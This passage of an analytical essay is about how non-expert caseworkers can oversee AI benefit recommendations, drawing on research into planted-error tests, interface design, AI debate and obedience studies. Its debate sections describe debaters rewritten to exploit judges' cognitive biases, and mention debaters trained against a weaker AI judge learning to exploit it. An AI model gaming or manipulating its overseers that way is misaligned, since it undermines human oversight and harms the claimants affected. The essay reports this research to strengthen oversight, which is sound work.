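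Collins, a sociologist, developed the idea partly from his own experience. He spent years among gravitational-wave physicists from the mid-1990s, and by the end of the decade he was taking part in their technical conversations. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins took up the objection of a disaffected project scientist, Bob Spero, who thought the team needed to understand more about the noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype was already about as sensitive as it had to be, and that the detectors' greater length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins could put one expert's objection to another and follow the reply. That ability would be very useful to a caseworker whose doctor and physiotherapist disagree, although following a reply doesn't guarantee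 knowing whether it is right.

Collins and Evans base their account on the separation principle, which holds that a community needs both practice and talk to develop its understanding, but an individual can acquire it from the talk alone. They go further with a strong hypothesis that somebody with only interactional expertise could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. To look for its limits, they ran imitation games with blind people, in which a judge asks questions and tries to tell who is pretending. They expected to find a point where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when they didn't.

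Critics doubt that language and practice separate so neatly. One of the original examples was Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger objected that she still had a body with a front and a back, so her understanding didn't come from language alone. Ribeiro found that people with deeper experience of a practice understood it better. Collins and Evans answer that such people have usually also heard more talk about the practice, so the finding is weak evidence against them. Their reply is fair, but the same overlap makes it hard to find evidence for their view, and they admit that their hypothesis is difficult to prove or disprove.

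The caseworker doesn't need the strong hypothesis to be true. After a year of weekly meetings with physiotherapists, she might know to ask whether a half-hour limit on sitting applied with or without painkillers, and whether it had changed since the letter. Knowing to ask these questions would help her notice doubtful recommendations, even if a surgeon could still tell that she wasn't a surgeon. Plaisance and Kennedy emphasise another skill she could use, translating between groups with different expertise. Collins and Evans accept that this skill is worth studying, but keep it separate from interactional expertise.

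There are practical difficulties too. It took Collins years to learn the language of one field, and the caseworker's files cover back problems, heart problems and depression. Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners. Goddiksen disputes this, but if Collins and Evans are right, a caseworker who reads AI summaries and rarely speaks to a clinician will lose what she has learned. Once she sounds like an expert, she may also begin to overrule the system as an expert would. The tutors' results suggest how badly this could turn out if her judgement hasn't improved as much as her vocabulary.

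### Testing overseers

The office could check its overseers' competence by confirming that they meet certain requirements, or by watching how they handle wrong recommendations. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss both. The left-hand column below paraphrases checklist items they suggest, and the right-hand column gives an observation a benefits office could make instead.

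| Checklist item | Observed performance |
|---|---|
| Somebody has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much | How many wrong recommendations she approves on quiet days and on busy ones |
| She has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations | Whether she treats files outside the tested range differently |
| There is a stop button | Whether she uses it when a whole batch is wrong, and how quickly |

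A checklist takes few resources, and an auditor can use the same one in many offices. It can also reveal faults that skill can't make up for, such as a missing stop button. But an office could meet every item on the list even if its caseworkers never catch an error. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, practically any arrangement could count as compliant. Observing performance gives direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it takes time and people who know how to run experiments, and the results from one office may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing performance when the checklist result is unclear. This is reasonable for low-stakes systems, but if a system can take away somebody's income, the office has good reason to test performance even when the checklist shows no problems.

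A simple test is to plant errors. The office takes old claims with known answers, makes some of the recommendations wrong, and mixes them with right ones. The share of planted errors a caseworker catches is an estimate of *s*, and the share of right recommendations she overrides is an estimate of *f*. Liu's proposed protocol for such tests also requires both wrong and right recommendations, so that nobody can do well by ignoring the AI.

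Estimating *f* takes far more cases than an office might expect. Suppose a caseworker wrongly overrides 3 per cent of correct recommendations. In a test with 100 correct recommendations, she would have about a one in five chance of overriding no more than one, which would suggest a rate of 1 per cent or less. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the difference between 1 and 3 per cent can determine whether she helps or does harm. The office could collect results over many months, or pool them across caseworkers to judge the arrangement as a whole.

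The planted errors also need to resemble the ones the system makes. If they are all misquoted letters, a caseworker can get full marks and still miss every omission. The number of planted errors also matters, because someone who keeps finding errors has good reason to stay alert, which a caseworker whose system is wrong once in 20 files lacks. One group of doctors in Pakistan, for example, could consult recommendations of which half contained errors. A more realistic test would put an occasional planted error into the caseworker's normal queue, with a safeguard that prevents the false recommendation from reaching a claimant.

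Liu adds that testers should measure what people can do before they see the AI's advice. In a trip-planning study, participants did badly on some cases where the advice was misleading, but they had done almost as badly on the same cases before seeing it. An office that looked only at the final answers would have blamed automation bias for errors that were mostly due to the difficulty of the task, and might have bought the wrong training.

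Records of planted errors would also help if a case went to court. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias influenced an overseer, and they expect courts to rely on experts who review her working conditions, including the time stamps on her decisions. A year of test results would give those experts much more evidence.

The office also has to know the right answers, which is easy for a quotation and much harder for a judgement. In the tutoring study, two experienced tutors labelled the replies separately and agreed on most of them, and a learning scientist settled the rest. A benefits office could ask specialists to label its test files the same way. If they can't agree whether a man could do seated work, that file doesn't belong in the test, because there is no right answer to mark the caseworker against.

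## The information non-expert overseers need

A caseworker who catches most planted errors in a test can still miss a real one if nothing on her screen reveals it. Showing her more information doesn't always help. Suppose the provider adds a paragraph to the recommendation about the warehouse worker, explaining that his reported range of movement is consistent with prolonged sitting. The caseworker still can't tell whether he could do seated work.

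The new paragraph is testimony, which the caseworker has to take on the system's word, so it is only as reliable as the system's record on similar questions. She can compare checkable information with something outside the system. If the page quotes the physiotherapist's letter and gives a page number, she can open the letter and spot a misquotation, however confidently the page is worded. What counts as checkable depends on the reader. A radiologist can look at the scan for pressure on a nerve root, but the caseworker can only decide whether to believe the sentence about it.

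A counterexample is often the easiest thing to check. A single psychiatrist's letter would refute the statement that the file shows no psychiatric treatment. If a second program searches the file for such a letter and gives the caseworker the page number, she can check it in a minute without trusting the program. If the search finds nothing, she has to trust a program or read all 200 pages.

The caseworker has to take an error rate on trust because she can't recount the errors herself. But an evaluator produced the figure by comparing the system's recommendations with known answers, and an auditor could repeat the count. Knowing that the system is wrong on 1 handwritten file in 4 gives her a reason to read a handwritten file closely, which a confident tone does not.

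### Explanations and split advice

Developers often try to help overseers by showing more of how a system reached its answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested two ways of doing this with 240 people who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Participants judged whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. An AI model gave an overall verdict on each listing and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of the participants, including some who saw these separate conclusions and some who did not, also got written explanations.

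Participants were right 61.8 per cent of the time with only the overall verdict, 63.1 per cent with the split verdicts, 63.9 per cent with an explanation and 66.9 per cent with both. They improved mainly because they disagreed less with a model that was better at the task than they were, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes. With both additions, they accepted more of the model's right verdicts than with the overall verdict alone (77.4 per cent, up from 67.8) but overrode fewer of its wrong ones (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8). Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

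Explanations by themselves raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent and made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong ones (40.0 per cent without them, 37.7 with them). This makes sense if the explanations worked as testimony, since they described the model's reasoning but added no facts about the car beyond the photographs and specifications everyone could already see. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors, because they looked at the model's reasoning instead of the case.

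The split verdicts did the most harm when the two parts agreed. Seeing that the verdicts on the photographs and the specifications matched raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut overrides of wrong ones from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement gave no indication that the overall verdict was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right equally often whether the two parts agreed or not. The two parts also came from the same model, so they were not independent.

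When the two parts conflicted, participants overrode wrong verdicts about equally often whether or not they saw the conflict (46.7 per cent when they did, 46.2 per cent when they didn't). Nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and conflicts didn't make errors more likely in this experiment, so the result can't show how people would respond to conflicts that did. The comparison also rests on only eight wrong verdicts of each type.

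A benefits office could easily make the same mistake by putting a green tick beside "medical letters", "scans" and "questionnaire" whenever the system's separate readings of them agree. The caseworker would probably approve more recommendations, including more wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate readings only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. For the warehouse worker, the page could state that he can sit all day according to the doctor's report, but only for half an hour according to the physiotherapist's letter, with a link to each. The caseworker can then check whether the two documents disagree.

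### When the system gives no recommendation

A system can sometimes help an overseer most by showing that it has no recommendation, which researchers call abstention. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 25 of the 100 files with handwritten notes and 25 of the other 900. If it abstained on the handwritten files and the office sent them to a specialist, the error rate of its recommendations would fall from 5 per cent to 2.8 per cent. The caseworker would then have to be more selective about overriding it, as with any more accurate system.

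The benefit also depends on how people react to a system that sometimes gives no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants picked an answer, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their minds. The system advised some participants every time, but showed the others "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle. The researchers measured how often people took its advice on the last two decisions.

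The effect of abstention depended on how good people thought they were with money. Among the 115 who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2 per cent took the advice when the system had always given it, and 53.3 per cent did when it had sometimes abstained. Those in this group who had seen it abstain also found dealing with its advice less tiring. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4 per cent with constant advice and 68.1 per cent with abstention, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

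A caseworker who knows she isn't a doctor probably resembles the larger group, so abstention is unlikely to make her more receptive to the recommendations she does get. That needn't worry the office, because the advice in this experiment was always right. Taking it could never be a mistake, so Wolczynski and colleagues couldn't test whether abstention helps people catch errors. They also withheld advice at random, so that participants would react to abstention itself and not to a pattern in it. A benefits system should instead abstain where it is likely to fail, and give a reason the caseworker can check by looking, such as "Pages 112 to 118 are handwritten."

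### Recording a judgement first

An office might ask the caseworker to write down her own answer before she sees the system's recommendation, hoping she will form her own judgement instead of deferring. The idea is sensible but has less direct support than one might expect. Everyone in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment recorded an answer first, as did the human judges in two of the debate experiments below, so these experiments can't show what happens when people skip that step.

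*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work that gives some indirect support for having overseers commit to an answer before they see advice. That work tested "cognitive forcing", or designs that make accepting advice harder, and found that it reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Requiring people to answer first is one way to make accepting advice harder.

A non-expert may also have trouble deciding what to write. If the caseworker has to guess whether the man's back allows seated work, she may grow attached to an unreliable guess. She would do better to record what she found in the documents, for example that two people examined him and gave different limits for sitting. She could then compare the recommendation with something she knows, and the office could see later whether it changed her mind.

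### How consultancy and debate work

So far the caseworker has had one system in front of her. She might learn more if another one argued back. Researchers compare two set-ups, in both of which a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, has to decide which answer is right. The simpler one is consultancy:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the man can do seated work.
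2. They assign one answer to an AI system, the consultant. In many experiments they assign the wrong answer half the time, since a judge in real life wouldn't know whether the system was right.
3. The consultant argues for its answer over a fixed number of rounds, and the judge can usually ask it questions.
4. The judge decides.

Debate adds an opponent:

1. The researchers take the same kind of question.
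2. They assign the two answers to two AI debaters, usually copies of one model.
3. Each debater makes its case, and in later rounds it can attack what the other has already argued.
4. The judge decides.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. A consultant told to argue for rejecting the claim will probably leave out the psychiatrist's letter, while a debater told to argue against rejection will look for that kind of evidence. Goldman hoped that laypeople could learn something similar by watching human experts answer each other.

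### Debates before human judges

The most encouraging results with human judges come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, decided whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. The AI systems all ran on GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancy sessions.

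Although the overall result for consultancy was flat, judges often changed their answers. They switched about three-quarters of the time when they began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and about half the time when they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. A single fluent adviser could therefore do a lot of good or harm, and the judges weren't very good at telling which was happening.

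Debate reduced how often judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer, from 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions to 8.6 per cent of debates. Sceptical judges improved under both set-ups, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them wasn't statistically significant.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how far to trust their own conclusions. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with results and is lower when the two match. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by claiming to be 50 per cent sure every time.

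In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate, a statistically significant improvement, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among judges who heard from a consultant.

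The headline overstates the result. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The judges in the debate group began below that, so if the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 per cent, which accounts for more than half of their 16-point gain. The percentages fit a group of about 92 judges, 53 of whom were right at the end, and a group that size could fairly easily do that well by guessing. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve, and the two groups finished only about nine points apart.

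Other findings could be more useful to an office. Judges who read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, were right 61.3 per cent of the time. When they were at least 85 per cent confident, they were right 75.0 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. When several judges' separate votes were combined, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. A caseworker's doubts after hearing both sides may therefore be a reason to refer the claim, and getting a colleague's separate opinion may be more useful than discussing the claim with them.

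### A critic whose claims the judge can check

Some of the benefit of debate may come from having someone find the relevant passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. The caseworker is allowed to read all 200 pages, but with 60 claims waiting she has little time to do so, which puts her close to the position of the judge who couldn't see the text.

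Elasky and colleagues tested what a critic adds when the judge can already see the problem and the proposed answer. A strong AI model wrote a computer program or answered a visual logic puzzle, then defended its answer. A weaker AI model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. Because the strong model defended its own answer, the comparison with consultancy was fairer than in experiments that force a consultant to defend an answer it would have rejected.

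The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising judges' scores by 7 to 16 points. The scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge who approved everything scored badly. The critic helped mostly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of right answers they rejected hardly changed.

In the other two pairings the critic made no difference, and Elasky and colleagues give two reasons. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge didn't check the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of these pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 31 per cent with one. In the other pairing, the figure fell from 67 to 53 per cent when there was a critic. These judges reported the critic's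 objection as something a participant had said, then moved on. In the three successful pairings, judges who heard a debate did their own checking at least 91 per cent of the time.

A critic who objects to a program can name an input that makes it fail. The judge can then work through that input to find out whether the objection is true, instead of just noting the critic's opinion. Similarly, the caseworker can't assess the opinion that "the man is too depressed to work," but she can confirm in a minute that "page 140 is a letter from a psychiatrist," which shows that the recommendation's statement about psychiatric treatment is false.

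Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening objection gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time as judges who saw the full debate. This matters in an office, where a caseworker might read one objection but is unlikely to read six speeches.

These results come from five pairings of AI models, and the two conditions failed together both times, so it's unclear from them which condition mattered more. AI judges also aren't people, and they differ considerably from each other. When Carro and colleagues also ran their debates before AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while a much smaller model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The case for giving a caseworker a critic therefore rests partly on an analogy between AI judges and people, though the idea that an objection is more useful when she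 can check it doesn't depend on AI judges.

### When style moves the verdict

A debate protects the judge only if an opponent's reply cancels out a misleading speech. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI debaters, one accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Both debaters were told to stick to the facts of the story. In most versions, the researchers had one side's later speeches rewritten to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding impressive jargon, including logical fallacies, or relying on a point the reader had met early on.

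The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was accusing the right person, and even though the opponent had a chance to answer. The estimated effects of the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which technique is most concerning.

The size of the effect is hard to generalize to other debates. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so their sample favours the more effective rewrites. But a model trained to win debates might discover better tricks than these. Carro and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

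The study leaves open whether learning to recognise the techniques by name would protect people, but it shows that few people spot one unprompted. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed bias, on which side and of what type. The 88 who identified the rewritten side had believed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. The 33 who could name the technique had believed that side 46 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for everyone else, but with so few people that gap may be due to chance. Because the questions came after the verdict, some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

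What people paid attention to mattered more. Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on factors such as motive or opportunity. Careful readers may be more likely to notice physical evidence, so pointing people towards it might not make them more accurate. But the result fits the finding that AI judges gained from a critic when they checked its claims.

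Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order in every version. The two in which the truthful side spoke first may simply have been easier. An office could still easily alternate the order as a precaution.

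### A one-page case file

The evidence doesn't justify making the caseworker follow a debate about every claim. Debates helped human judges modestly, and AI judges did about as well with a single objection as with a debate. A page built around what she can check would be shorter and harder to fill with persuasive prose. The table shows such a page for the warehouse worker, assuming his file does contain a psychiatrist's letter. The caseworker would fill in the first row before the rest of the page appeared.

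| Item | What it could contain for this claim | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own reading of the main documents | "Physiotherapist: half an hour's sitting. Doctor: a full day." | About half of Rahman and colleagues' judges who started right gave way to a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A written record would reveal such a switch. |
| Passages for and against, of similar length, with links and in varying order | The relevant lines from both reports | In Liu and colleagues' study, rewritten speeches moved verdicts, and people who focused on physical evidence were right more often. |
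| Conflicts between documents, with no ticks for agreement | "These two reports disagree about sitting. The system makes more mistakes when that happens." | In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, visible agreement cut overrides of wrong verdicts from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. |
| One objection from a second AI system, with a page number | "The recommendation reports no psychiatric treatment, but see page 140." | In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, one objection worked as well as a full debate, and the judges checked it. |
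| The error rate on files like this, and what the tests left out | "Wrong on 1 handwritten file in 4. Not tested on depression." | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations didn't help people catch errors, and cites studies in which information about reliability did help them judge advice. |
| What the system couldn't read or won't judge | "Pages 112 to 118 are handwritten. No recommendation on depression." | Abstention made no clear difference to how often most of Wolczynski and colleagues' participants took later advice, so admitting a gap probably costs little. |
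| The points total and the number needed | "9 points; 15 needed" | Overseers in Faas and colleagues' workshops liked concentrating on borderline cases. This is a preference, not a measure of how well they did. |
| Her decision and how sure she is | "Refer. Not sure about the depression." | Carro and colleagues' most confident judges were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. |

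The page leaves out the system's rationale, which the caseworker could open after recording her decision if she wanted to see how the system had interpreted a particular letter. Some evidence supports each item on the page, but it comes from research involving used cars, detective stories and computer programs, and the items may not work as well together. The office could check whether they do by running its planted-error test with both the old page and the new one.

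## The authority non-expert overseers need

The caseworker can write "Refer" at the bottom of her page only if the office has a doctor who will take the claim. Otherwise she can only approve or reject it, and she doesn't know enough about depression to do either with confidence. Gaube and colleagues list several things an overseer might do besides correcting an output, such as halting a process, flagging a case or escalating a decision. An office can grant some of these powers without the others, and each requires different knowledge.

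### Doubting an output and correcting it

| Power | What the caseworker must know to use it well | Cost of using it mistakenly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | Something is missing or doesn't fit | Some of a doctor's or provider's time |
| Delay the decision | A document or answer on its way could change the result | The claimant waits |
| Refer the claim | The recommendation is doubtful, and a particular person could settle it | The claimant waits, and a specialist loses time |
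| Override the recommendation | What the right decision is | A wrong decision |
| Stop the system | A fault is affecting many claims | Everyone in the queue waits |
| Report a pattern | Similar errors keep turning up | An analyst investigates a false alarm |

Only overriding requires her to know the right answer, so the other five powers suit somebody who can doubt an output but can't correct it. She should still be able to override when the documents settle the matter. If the system added up the points wrongly and the correct total qualifies the man for the benefit, she can override it without a doctor. But the psychiatrist's letter on page 140 doesn't prove that the man is too depressed to work, so she should refer the claim.

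Lange's four conditions for withholding deference would make good triggers for referral, because a non-expert overseer can often tell when one is met without knowing what the right decision is.

Some of these powers are useless unless somebody else has a matching duty. Her right to ask the doctor for his reasons achieves little if he can ignore her request, so the office should set a deadline and refer the claim elsewhere if he misses it. The office also has to decide whether claimants get paid during a delay.

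The power to stop the system is the most disruptive, but a non-expert can sometimes see the need to use it before anyone else. If the same sentence from one physiotherapist's letter appears in 12 people's recommendations, a caseworker can tell that something has gone wrong without assessing anyone's back. The office could let any caseworker pause a batch and leave the decision to restart it to somebody who understands the fault.

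### What a referral is worth

The caseworker whose overrides did more harm than good reviews 1,000 recommendations. She doubts 20 of the 50 wrong ones and, on average, 28.5 of the right ones.

Suppose she refers the same 48.5 claims to a physician who always decides correctly. The physician corrects the 20 errors and confirms the 28.5 correct recommendations, which leaves only the 30 errors she didn't notice. She is no better at judging recommendations than before, but referring the ones she doubts now reduces the number of errors.

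Real physicians make mistakes. If *p* is the share of the referred claims that the physician decides correctly, then:

wrong decisions = 30 + 48.5 × (1 − *p*)

| What happens to the 48.5 doubtful claims | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| The office accepts the recommendations | 50 |
| The caseworker overrides them | 58.5 |
| A physician decides, and is always right | 30 |
| A physician decides, and is right 90% of the time | 34.9 |
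| A physician decides, and is right 80% of the time | 39.7 |
| A physician decides, and is right 59% of the time | about 50 |
| A physician decides, and is right 50% of the time | 54.3 |

The break-even point is about 59 per cent because the system was right on 28.5 of these 48.5 claims. A physician who is right less often than that adds errors. Physicians may struggle to reach 59 per cent if the claims sent to them are unusually hard. In the tutoring study, for example, the AI's mistakes were concentrated in cases that people also found difficult.

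The physician may also defer to the system. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did much worse after a wrong suggestion. If the recommendation swayed the physician to the same degree, about 46 wrong decisions would remain and most of the benefit would disappear. The office should therefore keep the recommendation out of the referral. The caseworker could instead send the file, point to page 140, and ask a question such as whether the man's depression would stop him from holding a desk job.

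At half an hour each, the 48.5 referrals would also take the physician about 24 hours, or roughly 73 minutes for each of the 20 errors corrected. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would take 500 hours and correct 50 errors, or ten hours per error. The physician would therefore correct about eight times as many errors per hour by reviewing only the claims the caseworker doubts, even though most of those doubts are mistaken.

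Claimants bear part of the cost too. Suppose all the recommendations are rejections and a referral takes three weeks. If the office pays people while they wait, it spends about 86 weeks of benefit on the 28.5 who turn out not to qualify. If it doesn't pay them, 20 people who are too ill to work go three weeks without the money. Paying during the wait seems the better choice, and still costs much less than overriding, which would award those 28.5 people the benefit with no end date.

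The office can reduce referrals by letting the caseworker correct errors she can prove. If 8 of the 20 errors are faulty totals or similar slips she can prove from the documents, she can override those and refer the other 40.5 claims. If the physician then judged every referred claim correctly, there would still be only 30 errors left.

### Why formal authority goes unused

The caseworker may have all six powers and rarely use any of them. If she has to clear 60 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has seven and a half minutes for each. A referral form that takes 15 minutes uses the time she needs for two other claims, and her manager will see that she missed her target but not that she caught an error. The simplest remedy is to count a referral as a completed claim and allow extra time for the form. The office would then need to check that she wasn't referring claims just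 to clear her queue.

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, could make the time pressure much worse. Suppose an agent requests records, updates the file and sends letters, and asks the caseworker to approve ten steps per claim. She would have to approve 600 steps a day, which leaves 45 seconds for each if she does nothing else. A more sensible design would require her approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as sending a rejection letter, and let her inspect the rest when she chooses.

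Fear of blame also discourages overrides. A caseworker who overrides a correct recommendation is alone in her mistake, whereas one who approves a wrong recommendation shares the mistake with a system that her managers chose.

Paperwork can add to this imbalance. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the measures researchers should evaluate. These requirements might prevent some bad overrides, but people will probably disagree less often, even when they are right, if disagreeing means a meeting and approving takes only a click. An office could even out the burden by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

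### Nurses who obeyed and nurses who refused

Rank can stop people from using even an obvious right to refuse. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study in which a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 night-duty nurses at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

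The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules didn't allow nurses to give medication on a telephoned order. Yet 21 of the 22 nurses went to give it before a hidden observer stopped them. (The researchers had invented the drug, and the pills were harmless.)

The nurses didn't need to know pharmacology to refuse, because the label and the rules gave them enough reason. Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 hadn't noticed the overdose, while the rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. An office would have to deal with these two failures differently, because a clearer page might help a caseworker who misses a discrepancy but not one who sees it and assumes there must be a good reason for it.

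The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused, so the rule gave the nurses authority they couldn't easily use. At another hospital, 31 of 33 nurses and student nurses who only read about the situation said they would have refused. The comparison is rough, because most of them were students and they had nothing at stake. Still, an office shouldn't rely on its caseworkers' assurances that they would speak up.

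In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses but changed three things. The caller used the name of a real physician at the hospital, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only two nurses prepared to give the overdose. Because all three changes were made at once, the study can't show which one mattered. A familiar doctor's name would probably make an order more believable, so I would not attribute the drop in obedience to the name.

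JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss decisions with others. It also cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who refused a doctor's order felt more personally responsible than those who complied. Both explanations are plausible, but having colleagues nearby isn't always enough. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, in which 48 teams treated a simulated child in an emergency. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug, and half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged each other less.

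Research outside hospitals also suggests that rank and the influence of other people both matter. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give somebody what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent continued to the highest voltage. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate and directive the experimenter was, and on whether other people pressed participants to disobey.

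An AI system has no rank, but a manager can give its recommendations authority by presenting them as the office's view. The hospital studies suggest giving the caseworker a named colleague to consult, preferably one who doesn't manage her, and telling her that the final check is hers. She also needs to see that colleagues who question recommendations don't suffer for it.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

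Green thinks the problem is more fundamental than workload or rank. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rely on people to tell good algorithmic outputs from bad ones and override only the bad ones, which research suggests they can't do reliably.

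Public servants defer too much in some cases and too little in others. The staff in the British job centres hardly ever overruled the assessors. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

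Some regulators treat frequent agreement as a sign that oversight isn't real. Green objects that people's overrides are usually mistaken, so encouraging more of them won't help. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, only 50 were wrong. If the office required its caseworkers to override 10 per cent, at least half of their 100 overrides would be mistakes. A very low override rate is a reason to investigate, but setting a high rate as a target would lead to mistaken overrides.

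Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt and shift the blame to front-line staff. His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use such a system.

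Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then needs to be good enough to do so. This is a strong criticism of the court's reasoning, though it doesn't rule out advice that properly changes some decisions but not others.

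His evidence against individual oversight is strongest for predictions. He says that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. The caseworker, however, can check the file to see whether the physiotherapist wrote a particular sentence. Evaluating the conclusion about seated work is closer to the judge's problem.

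Most of the research Green cites also concerns people who decide whether to follow or override an output. A caseworker with the same ability to spot errors can raise the number of wrong decisions to 58.5 by overriding or lower it to 30 by referring. Evidence that people override badly is therefore a good reason to limit their power to override, but it doesn't show that their doubts are worthless. Green says that how far better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question, though he doubts that training and design could solve the problem completely.

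His second objection would still apply even if they did. If an overseer caught every wrong match in a facial recognition system, the police would still be using it for surveillance that critics consider unjust, and good oversight might even make the system harder to oppose.

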